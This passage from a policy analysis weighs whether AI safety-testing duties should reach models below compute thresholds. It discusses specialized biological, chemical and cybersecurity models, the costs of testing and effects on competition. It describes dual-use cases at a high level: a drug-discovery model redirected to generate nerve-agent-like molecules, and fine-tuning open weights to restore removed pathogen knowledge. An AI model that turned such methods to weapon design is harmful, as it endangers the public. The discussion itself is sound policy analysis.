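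These figures measure time, not compute, so they don't prove that the followers stay below the threshold. Some earlier followers did. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. A developer that combines similar efficiency with distillation could follow the frontier closely without ever being required to test its models.

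Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models from followers, who can train specifically for them. The real gap in dangerous abilities could therefore be longer than three months. Early testing can add to the warning time. If a company finds a dangerous ability three months before it releases a model and reports it then, the warning comes three months earlier.

Three to seven months leaves little time to respond to a dangerous result. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment, approvals or analysis, so producing a warning from such a trial could take most of a three-month gap. New York's law needed at least nine months to take effect after legislators had settled its wording. A legislature that waited for a dangerous result before extending its tests to smaller models would probably finish after an open-weight model had caught up.

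A half-year lead can still be valuable for cybersecurity. Software companies can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent, and each flaw they fix stays fixed for everyone who installs the update. There is no similar remedy in biology, because vaccines, stockpiles and checks on DNA orders take longer to build, and a person who wants to make a pathogen doesn't need a better model than the defenders have.

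Nobody can recall an open-weight model after a bad test result, and people who have copies can apply methods that did not exist when it was released. A model that was harmless at release may therefore become dangerous later, without any change to its original training compute. The last chance to prevent its spread is before publication, when a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to test its capabilities.

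A warning from a larger model also changes the arithmetic of that decision. Suppose that closed models have shown a dangerous ability and that an open-weight model three months behind has a 10% chance of sharing it. Suppose too that one in 50 such models would lead to a $1 billion loss, and that a test has an even chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of testing is

0.10 × 0.5 × (1,000,000,000 / 50) = $1 million

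The expected benefit is $1 million, twice the cost of a $500,000 evaluation. For a university's model that is years behind the frontier, the chance might be 0.01% and the expected benefit $1,000, which is less than the cost of a $5,000 set of automated tests. The early-warning argument is sound for the university's model, but a fixed compute threshold exempts both models if their training compute is below it.

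## Small specialized models in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

A model built for one domain can become highly capable with a tiny fraction of the compute specified by any current threshold, so low compute is poor evidence that such a model is safe. It is more useful to ask how much difficult work a person would still have to do after using it. A great deal remains in chemistry and biology, but much less in cybersecurity, where attackers already use cheap open-weight models.

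The four laws cover only general models, so lowering their thresholds would not bring specialized ones under them. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* explains that the European guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some biological models meet the compute condition, but they produce protein or DNA sequences instead of language.

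### Why a narrow model needs little compute

A general language model learns from text on many subjects, while a protein model learns from sequences made from 20 kinds of amino acid and may have only one task, such as predicting the shape into which a sequence folds. Scientists have already done much of the hard work of collecting the data in a standard form. The Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 experimentally determined structures, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The developer can also measure success clearly by comparing each predicted shape with the measured one.

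Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Training compute is known for only a few of them and ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that compute is probably a smaller limit on these models' capabilities than the supply of good data, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

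This also weakens the early-warning argument, because tests of the largest language models give little warning about a protein model, which learns different skills from different data.

### A drug-discovery model turned toward poisons

The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. A Swiss conference on weapons control had asked the company how someone might misuse its technology.

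The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with predictive models. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points if it is likely to be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range they had set. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

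The computer was a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. If it performed a trillion operations a second, six hours of work would come to

10^12 × 21,600 ≈ 2 × 10^16 operations

That is about two billionths of the European threshold. This figure excludes MegaSyn's earlier training, but even if that training took a hundred thousand times as much compute, the total would be about 2 × 10^21 operations.

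The company made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed that the software was easy to redirect but did not show how toxic its output was.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, accepted that the tools were easy to misuse but thought the danger very low. Anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew how to reverse the scoring, and could do it for about $100 in cloud computing. The models could not reliably tell whether a molecule was practical to make, and a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity. Above all, existing chemical weapons are already lethal enough, so an attacker has little reason to want a new one.

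Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The researchers worried about the business of making chemicals to order, which they called "poorly regulated", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). But *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) argues that making such weapons takes expertise, controlled ingredients and equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state groups. It also warns that even small reductions in these barriers could help an attacker.

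Von Csefalvay has the stronger argument about toxic molecules. A list of 40,000 more would be of little use to a group that lacks the skill to make them, and a group with that skill can already choose from known weapons. A compulsory test would also tell a regulator little about which drug-discovery models to worry about. Nearly all of them would get the same result, because almost any software that can steer away from toxicity can also steer toward it.

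### Protein and genome models

Biological models are more useful to a skilled attacker, because they could help create a new or altered virus worse than any in nature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, calls this raising the "ceiling" of harm. Language models, by contrast, could help people with little training do what experts already can.

One of the largest biological models is Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization. It has 40 billion parameters, and its training data contained more than nine trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to BioAtlas' *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026). The usual formula gives

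6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 22% of the European threshold and 2% of the American one. Most biological models are much smaller. Training one with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and cost around $31,000 in chip rental at $2.50 per chip-hour.

These models save skilled researchers trial and error. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of finding out which hosts a virus can infect. This used to take animal experiments, but models can increasingly predict it. Such predictions help vaccine designers and could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Researchers have used genome models to help design new viruses that infect bacteria, and the article reports concern that similar methods could work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

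RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the danger of 57 leading biological tools for their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

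A red rating reflects what a tool can do and how easy it is to get, not the chance that someone will cause a disaster with it. The index rated 23% of its tools red, but it covered only leading tools, so the share among all biological models would probably be smaller. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the red tools used more compute than the rest, which would have to be true for a compute threshold to pick them out.

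Few developers test their own models for risks. In Epoch AI's catalogue, 2.3% of models, or about 28, came with a report of any risk-related test. Leading general language models made up 68% of those, which leaves about nine biological models out of well over a thousand. Because so few small biological models have been tested, the lack of reported danger is weak evidence that they are safe.

Still, requiring a full evaluation of every model would be a poor use of money. At $500,000 each, testing all 1,196 would cost about $600 million, and university groups whose models cost less to train than to test would pay much of that. A testing requirement in California or the EU would also miss many developers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 biological tools from 76 countries.

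### How much protection laboratory work gives

A biological design can cause harm only if someone turns it into a living organism, and a sequence that a model rates as plausible may not work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk, although it described many of the studies as speculative or weak in their methods. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also supports this view, since access to AI gave novices no clear advantage.

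However, that trial tested beginners who used general chatbots. Trained biologists with laboratories are the people most able to exploit a protein model, and they are already familiar with the remaining work. But there are few of them, and hardly any want to cause a pandemic. The protection comes partly from the difficulty of the work and partly from how few people have both the skill and the motive.

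The difficulty of laboratory work can keep the danger low without making a model harmless. Suppose a skilled attacker has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous design without the model and a 50% chance with it, and the laboratory work then succeeds 1% of the time. The model raises the overall chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is still small but five times as large. If laboratory work later became easier and succeeded 10% of the time, the attacker would have a 5% chance with the same model.

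The work appears to be getting easier. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that some AI systems could generate hypotheses and design experiments that had previously taken teams of experts weeks or months. It warned that specialized knowledge and laboratory skills could spread more widely as a result. An open-weight biological model released today would still be in circulation if that happened.

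General AI agents could also help people use specialized tools they don't know how to operate themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines agents that plan and carry out scientific work with such tools, and stresses that the tools differ in risk. An agent and a protein model might each pass a test alone and still be dangerous together. The agent's developer can usually test this best, because it can connect the agent to public biological tools. This would spare the academics who built the tools from testing them, but it would miss combinations that involve a capable open-weight agent trained below the threshold.

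### Small models that find software flaws

Attackers can exploit a software flaw without a laboratory. The small models in the 2026 tests are mostly general-purpose rather than built for hacking, but hacking is a narrow task, like protein design, because code has strict rules and software can check the results.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort asked whether cheaper models could recognize some of the same flaws. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI systems that find and fix such flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model.

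AISLE gave eight models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained a 17-year-old flaw, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight found the flaw. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the European threshold. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

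AISLE later tested whether models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. It showed six models the original and repaired code three times each. They flagged the original in all 18 runs, but also wrongly flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. If a model made that mistake as often on all safe code, it would raise 666 false alarms in a program with 999 safe functions and one flawed one. The real number would probably be lower, because most safe code looks less like a known flaw. A person or another program would still have to sort through the results.

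*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, tested the harder job of finding a flaw without being told where it was. None of the three leading and two open-source models tested found two of the Mythos flaws without what Semgrep called "extremely revealing hints". *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same criticism of AISLE's first tests.

AISLE then built a simple program that scans whole codebases with small models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that this program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. Together, these tests suggest that a small model is poor at hacking by itself but can be a useful part of a system that selects what it examines and checks its answers, so testing the model alone could understate the danger.

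An expert can already find flaws in code, but a cheap model lets them search far more code than they have time to read. AISLE's tests did not include complete attacks, and none of the small models reproduced the most inventive step in the attack that Mythos built. A skilled attacker could supply that step or look for easier targets.

Attackers seem to prefer easier targets. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency mainly blamed the wide availability of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to commercial models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The software lets attackers search more thoroughly, work faster and spend less.

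The agency found no new weaknesses or tools in the attacks, which were easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the exemption to some extent, because most of these attacks do far less than catastrophic damage and the best response is better security. But it also shows a limit of capability testing. Evaluators usually test whether a model can do something that attackers couldn't do before, so they can miss a model that makes familiar attacks cheap enough to run against thousands of organizations.

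The agency's account doesn't separate attacks with open models from attacks with resold access to commercial ones, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from models below the thresholds, though some very likely did. Training Kimi K2, one of the open-weight models that found the FreeBSD flaw, took less than a third of the compute set by the European threshold. Testing Kimi K2 alone might have prevented little, since attackers could have switched to another open model. Testing all capable open-weight models before release would have a better chance of preventing harm.

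### The 10^23 line for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^23 training operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. The order's general threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the federal government on their security measures and red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the four current laws contains a similar threshold for biological models.

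The table shows how the biological line would apply to five models.

| Model | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the biological line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Protein sequences | Between 10^22 and 10^23 | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein sequences and structures | About 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2 | DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
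| Galactica-120B | Scientific text, with some biological data | Over 10^23 | No, because most of its data were text |

Soon after the order, Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological models and found only xTrimoPGLM-100B above its compute threshold, although more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American reporting requirement might not have applied to them. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

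The threshold would have exempted most academic groups. Reaching it costs about $174,000 in chip rental, and most biological models have at most a few billion parameters. Epoch AI calculated at the time that the compute used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, which suggested that many more would soon cross the threshold. Growth has since slowed. The largest known run in Epoch AI's 2026 survey used around 10^24 FLOP, whereas eightfold annual growth from the mid-2023 maximum of 6 × 10^23 would have led to about 3 × 10^26 three years later.

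The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion tokens could therefore fall outside it even if the training data included all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. Assuming 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, the proteins would make up only 14% of the data. The model would also be below the general threshold.

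A lower compute threshold is a reasonable way to find the largest biological models, which matter because other developers build on them. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of those use the ESM-2 family. But ESM-2 would have been below the threshold, as would most tools made for a single dangerous task. A regulator would have to ask what a model does and what data it was trained on to find such models.

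### Tests that fit the model

Standard tests for general models are mostly useless for a protein model, which can't answer questions in words and has no refusals for evaluators to overcome. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that even for models that can answer in words, a common set of questions about weapons of mass destruction mainly measures knowledge. A model might correctly answer questions about dangerous chemicals without being able to design one. *The LLM Mirage* proposes asking the model for designs instead and measuring their predicted effects.

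That is closer to what a biological or chemical model does, but a successful test leaves the evaluator with dangerous designs. Urbina and colleagues stopped after the computer run for this reason and didn't narrow down the results. A university group that ran such tests would need secure computers and rules about who could see the output. Evaluators can reduce the danger by testing on harmless substitutes, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, but they have to judge how far the result applies to dangerous agents.

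These tests are also immature. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that researchers have built several biological tests for general AI but still lack basic measurements of specialized models. If a law required a "capability evaluation" of every protein model today, developers would have to invent their own.

A structured review would be cheaper and easier to carry out. RAND is developing a calculator in which developers enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. The calculator depends on honest answers and doesn't certify that a model is safe. But developers could use it without producing anything dangerous, and it could identify the minority of tools that deserve an expert's attention.

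To reduce the risk, the makers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. Epoch AI cautions that if a model's weights are public, someone can fine-tune it on the missing data and restore the ability that the omission removed. A test before release should therefore include an attempt at this fine-tuning.

### Everyday harms are a separate problem

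Small models also cause harm unrelated to weapons or hacking. For example, a model that an employer uses to screen job applicants might wrongly reject more women than men. Training a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the European threshold, and such a model could affect thousands of applicants a year.

Legislators set compute thresholds to find models that might contribute to rare disasters. Critics sometimes cite biased hiring models as proof that the thresholds fail, but the effect of such a model depends mainly on how an employer uses it, and a test for dangerous capabilities would not detect the bias. Suppose a model accepts 30% of male applicants and 21% of equally qualified women. Anyone can find that gap by comparing the two rates, without a virologist or a simulated computer network, and it would be just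 as unfair if the model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on such systems based on their purpose, and developers below the compute threshold still have to meet them.

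## Whether testing every model would favour large companies

Requiring every developer to test every model would probably do little to shield the leading AI companies from their strongest rivals, because the cost of computing already keeps almost everyone else out of that competition. If the tests were expensive, though, the rule could drive away many of the small developers who publish cheap models. Defenders of thresholds expect a larger effect on competition. Transformer warns that universal testing would "entrench the market dominance of AI's biggest companies", meaning that large firms would grow stronger because the rule would burden their smaller rivals more. Appenzeller and Perault expect heavy compliance costs to leave a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers.

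### How a fixed cost changes a market

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in revenue, and 0.02% for a company with $10 billion. If both normally keep 15% of revenue as profit, the rule turns the startup's $1.5 million profit into a $500,000 loss and reduces the large company's profit from $1.5 billion to $1.498 billion.

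Many AI startups make no profit and live on investors' money. A startup with $9 million in the bank that spends $500,000 a month can last 18 months. After paying the $2 million for testing, it can last only 14 months, so it has to raise money sooner, with less progress to show investors.

Some developers would withdraw their models. A developer that has already built a model compares what the model will earn with the cost of keeping it legal, and ignores what it spent on training because that money is gone. If compliance cost $2 million a year, the developer would keep a model that earned $3 million a year after running costs and withdraw one that earned $1 million. The withdrawn models would therefore mostly be ones with few paying users.

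The effect on newcomers is harder to see and possibly larger. If 100 founders had expected profits spread evenly between zero and $10 million before the duty, a $2 million cost would deter about 20 of them. These would be the 20 least valuable entrants if founders predict their own success accurately. If their predictions are worthless, the 20 would have done as well on average as the others. In that case, if five in every 100 entrants become serious competitors of the large companies, the duty would keep out about one of them.

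A startup can also sell itself to a large company that already employs evaluators. The buyer might add the startup's model to its testing program for $300,000 a year, which is $1.7 million less than the startup would pay to test it alone. The startup would then be worth that much more each year to the buyer than to its founders, even if the buyer didn't improve the product.

Unlike in this example, a real testing duty would apply to each model. If the large company releases 20 models a year, it pays $40 million, or 0.4% of its revenue, and the gap between the two firms shrinks from a thousandfold to fiftyfold. The price of the test matters more. A $500,000 evaluation would take 5% of the startup's revenue, while a $5,000 set of automated tests would take 0.05%. The startup would still pay a far larger share of its revenue than the large company would for the same tests, but a cost of 0.05%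 would not force it to close.

Large developers can also get some testing at a discount. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their listed price. A startup would probably have to pay full price if its evaluator needed the same models.

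### App developers after Europe's data protection law

Economists can check this reasoning against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that process EU residents' personal data, and small firms have to follow most of it.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, about a third, within a year. The number of new apps fell from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000. The economists attributed both declines to the GDPR. They estimated that the drop in new apps would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32% in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

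Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had deleted many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then removed those whose developers had not updated them. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, well before the law took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the number in its store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018, then continued a slow decline that had started in 2016.

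The Oxford objection is convincing about exits, since a purge by the platform explains such a large one-day loss much better than thousands of separate decisions by developers would. It is weaker on new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. But entry had begun to fall in both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app market may have been filling up anyway. The law affected developers worldwide, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison, and the halving of entry is best treated as an upper estimate of the law's effect.

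A survey gives more direct evidence of a smaller effect. In October 2019 Janßen and colleagues asked 650 German app developers about the law. One in seven had taken an app off the market because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The most common complaint, from 85%, was administrative burden, and 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details. The survey did not include developers who had already gone out of business.

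The app data also suggest that it is hard to foresee which entrants will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. If the law had discouraged only hopeless projects, the number of successful apps would have barely changed. AI developers face similar uncertainty, because they can't predict much about whether customers will want a model from its compute. A testing duty that deterred startups could therefore deter some good ones.

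### Web vendors after the same law

A fall in the number of apps does not necessarily strengthen large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured concentration directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by recording which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

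Economists usually measure market concentration by summing the squares of each firm's market share, and a modest shift in share can raise that total by 17%. If one vendor has 30% of a market and 70 vendors have 1% each, the total is 900 + 70 = 970. It rises by 17% if the largest vendor grows to just under 33% by taking share from the others.

Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Websites' choices caused the change, so the study does not show that compliance costs put small vendors out of business. Websites may have trusted a well-known vendor to obey the law, or expected it to survive a fine.

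Businesses that buy AI could behave the same way. A hospital that cannot judge whether a startup's model is safe may choose a large company's model, whether or not the startup has to test. A recognized test could then help the startup by giving it a result to show the hospital. An exempt startup can volunteer for the same test, but many customers will not know which voluntary tests to trust.

### Small companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

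Financial reporting rules offer evidence about sales of companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed on American stock exchanges to strengthen and document their financial controls. Much of that work costs nearly as much at a small company as at a large one.

*Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, 2009) studied takeovers of listed companies. A company bought by a private owner usually leaves the stock market and escapes the Act, while one bought by another listed company does not. The study compared how often private buyers acquired American companies before and after the Act, using takeovers of foreign companies outside its reach to account for other market changes. Small American companies became more likely to sell to private buyers in the year after the Act passed, but larger ones showed little change.

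This study has a better design than the app study because it includes a comparison group, and it supports the idea that a fixed compliance cost affects small firms most. But the firms left the regulated market while staying in their industries, and they did not necessarily sell to larger competitors. An AI developer could similarly avoid the rule by keeping a model for its own use, offering it only in countries without the rule, or building on another company's model instead of its own. The last option would help large developers most because a competitor would become their customer.

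### Where computing already limits entry

Testing would add little to the cost of developing a frontier model. Appenzeller and Perault's estimate implies that the $174 million chip bill for a 10^26 FLOP run is only a tenth of the model's development cost. If so, the total is about $1.7 billion, and a $2 million testing requirement would add about 0.1%. Any company able to raise that much could cover the tests too. The shortage of money and chips protects the leading companies from competition far more than testing would.

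For small developers, an expert evaluation could cost more than the rest of a model's development. Fine-tuning an existing model may take $10,000 of computing, so a $500,000 evaluation would multiply the bill by about 50. The comparison with apps works best here, because many apps were also cheap to make, and publishing one on the Play Store took a single $25 fee. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by late 2025, most of them variants of others. Even a $5,000 set of tests for each would cost more than $10 billion in total, so their makers would delete most of them or move them to a site the law doesn't cover.

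If a requirement to test every model led universities and hobbyists to release fewer free models, large companies would benefit somewhat. Small free models compete with paid ones for routine work such as sorting emails or summarizing documents. Large companies publish free models too, so a larger share of the remaining free models would come from companies like Google. Competition among the most capable models would hardly change.

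Testing alone would probably have smaller effects than the GDPR, because the GDPR also limited how developers could earn money. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue afterwards. A testing duty would add a cost but would take away a source of income only if a model failed. However, some versions of universal testing would make developers wait for an outside examiner before launching a product, which the GDPR did not.

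### Staying small to stay exempt

A universal duty has one advantage over a threshold, because nobody can avoid it by staying small. The classic evidence that firms stay small to avoid duties comes from France, where many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, so hiring the 50th worker can cost much more than hiring the 49th.

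Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms clustered just below the 50-employee threshold, with more than twice as many manufacturers at 49 employees as at 50. Some productive firms that would otherwise have grown had stopped at 49. The economists fitted a model of how firms choose their size to these numbers, and estimated that the rules cost affected firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not easily fall, or 0.9% if they could.

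Some of those firms apparently kept growing but reported fewer workers than they had. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, at the French statistics institute, found a much weaker pattern in payroll records than in tax records. Developers might be tempted to underreport compute in the same way, because they count their own operations.

American companies have responded to a financial threshold too. For several years regulators excused small listed companies from the costliest part of Sarbanes-Oxley if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies near that threshold with a control group. Some of those below it invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and released more bad news, all of which helped keep the value of their shares down.

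AI developers would find it easier to stay below a threshold than these firms did, because they choose the size of a training run in advance and lose little capability by making it slightly smaller. The table shows how far a developer would have to cut a run to stay just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the last column converts that cut into time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, cutting a run by a factor of k sets the developer back log k / log 3 years.

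| Planned run (FLOP) | Cut needed | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 17% | 2 months |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 8 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 80% | 18 months |
| 10^26 | 90% | 25 months |

A startup that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would save about $3.5 million in chip rental by stopping at the European threshold of 10^25. If it had planned well, the last few million dollars of computing would have been barely worth their price, so it would lose little by giving them up. Avoiding a compliance bill of about €1 million could easily persuade it to stop there. A company that planned to use 10^26 FLOP would not accept a two-year delay to avoid the same bill. Developers would therefore cluster below the threshold mainly if they had planned to train slightly above it.

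The US thresholds give small developers hardly any reason to limit their training compute. A startup with modest revenue that crosses 10^26 FLOP has only the basic duties, which cost almost nothing compared with the training run. Anthropic tests its many models below that threshold anyway, so their number is weak evidence that the company is avoiding the threshold.

French firms that stay at 49 workers to avoid rules that start at 50 produce less than they could. An AI developer that stays below the compute threshold can still improve its model in other ways, such as distillation or using more compute when the model answers. The main loss is then information about what the model can do, because a model almost as capable as the one planned goes without the required tests.

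If every new model had to be tested, developers would have a reason to release fewer models, present new models as updates of old ones, or combine several specialized models into one product. Large companies with many models would gain most from avoiding tests in these ways.

### The charge that large labs want the rules

Since at least 2023, critics have accused the leading AI companies of seeking regulation to hold back competitors. That year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. David Sacks made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, a year before attacking its draft bill. When an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, it is called regulatory capture.

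The charge is plausible in principle. A company that already employs a team of evaluators could easily afford a $500,000 test, and would gain if the test stopped a rival. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, when few companies besides OpenAI could build them.

But a company that wanted testing rules to burden small rivals would ask for rules without exemptions, and the leading labs have mostly asked for exemptions. In the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only developers with large AI revenues or research budgets. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which applied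 only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That bill would not have helped them burden small competitors, and their opposition suggests that they worried about the burden on themselves.

The lobbying over SB 53 supports the same conclusion. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that pressure from the technology industry had weakened the law at the expense of safety and liability provisions. CSIS found more generally that the strictest state bills failed, and that those that became law are modest and "mirror industrial practice".

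This is better evidence that large companies soften the rules they face than that they use rules against startups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates suspected Anthropic of softening rules through its draft federal bill, which they thought was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite that provision.

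Sacks disliked the draft because he feared it would cost startups too much, while the safety advocates feared it would not restrain large companies enough. A bill could do both if it required a lot of paperwork from everyone but gave regulators little power to act on it.

Laws that copy industry practice can also give large companies an advantage, even if those companies sincerely support the laws for safety reasons. In a hypothetical case, a leading lab already spends $5 million a year on evaluations, and a law that makes them compulsory might cost it another $100,000 for records and legal advice. A startup with no testing program would have to pay for the whole evaluation.

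Rules often attract supporters with very different aims. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' profits don't show how much people drank. In 2009 public health groups and Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, both backed a law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Even if the law did protect the company, it could also have reduced smoking.

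Legislators can still use a company's motive to decide what to check. If a large lab helped to draft a testing rule, they should check who is exempt, whether the required tests match the lab's own methods, and who may conduct them. The same applies to opponents of a rule. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would have to pay for tests, which is a reason to check its estimate of the cost but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

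### California's proposal for all AI companies

On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that come close to a universal duty. The state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing from training through deployment. SB 53 lets developers set their own standards.

Read literally, "all AI companies" includes a startup whose model took 10^23 FLOP to train, and possibly one that only sells software built on someone else's model. But the same announcement describes the plan as independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests a narrower scope. The listed recommendations set no compute or revenue limit for the baseline standards and don't exempt small developers. A bill would have to define who is covered, and a broad definition would end the exemption below 10^26 FLOP, while a narrow one could leave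 it almost unchanged.

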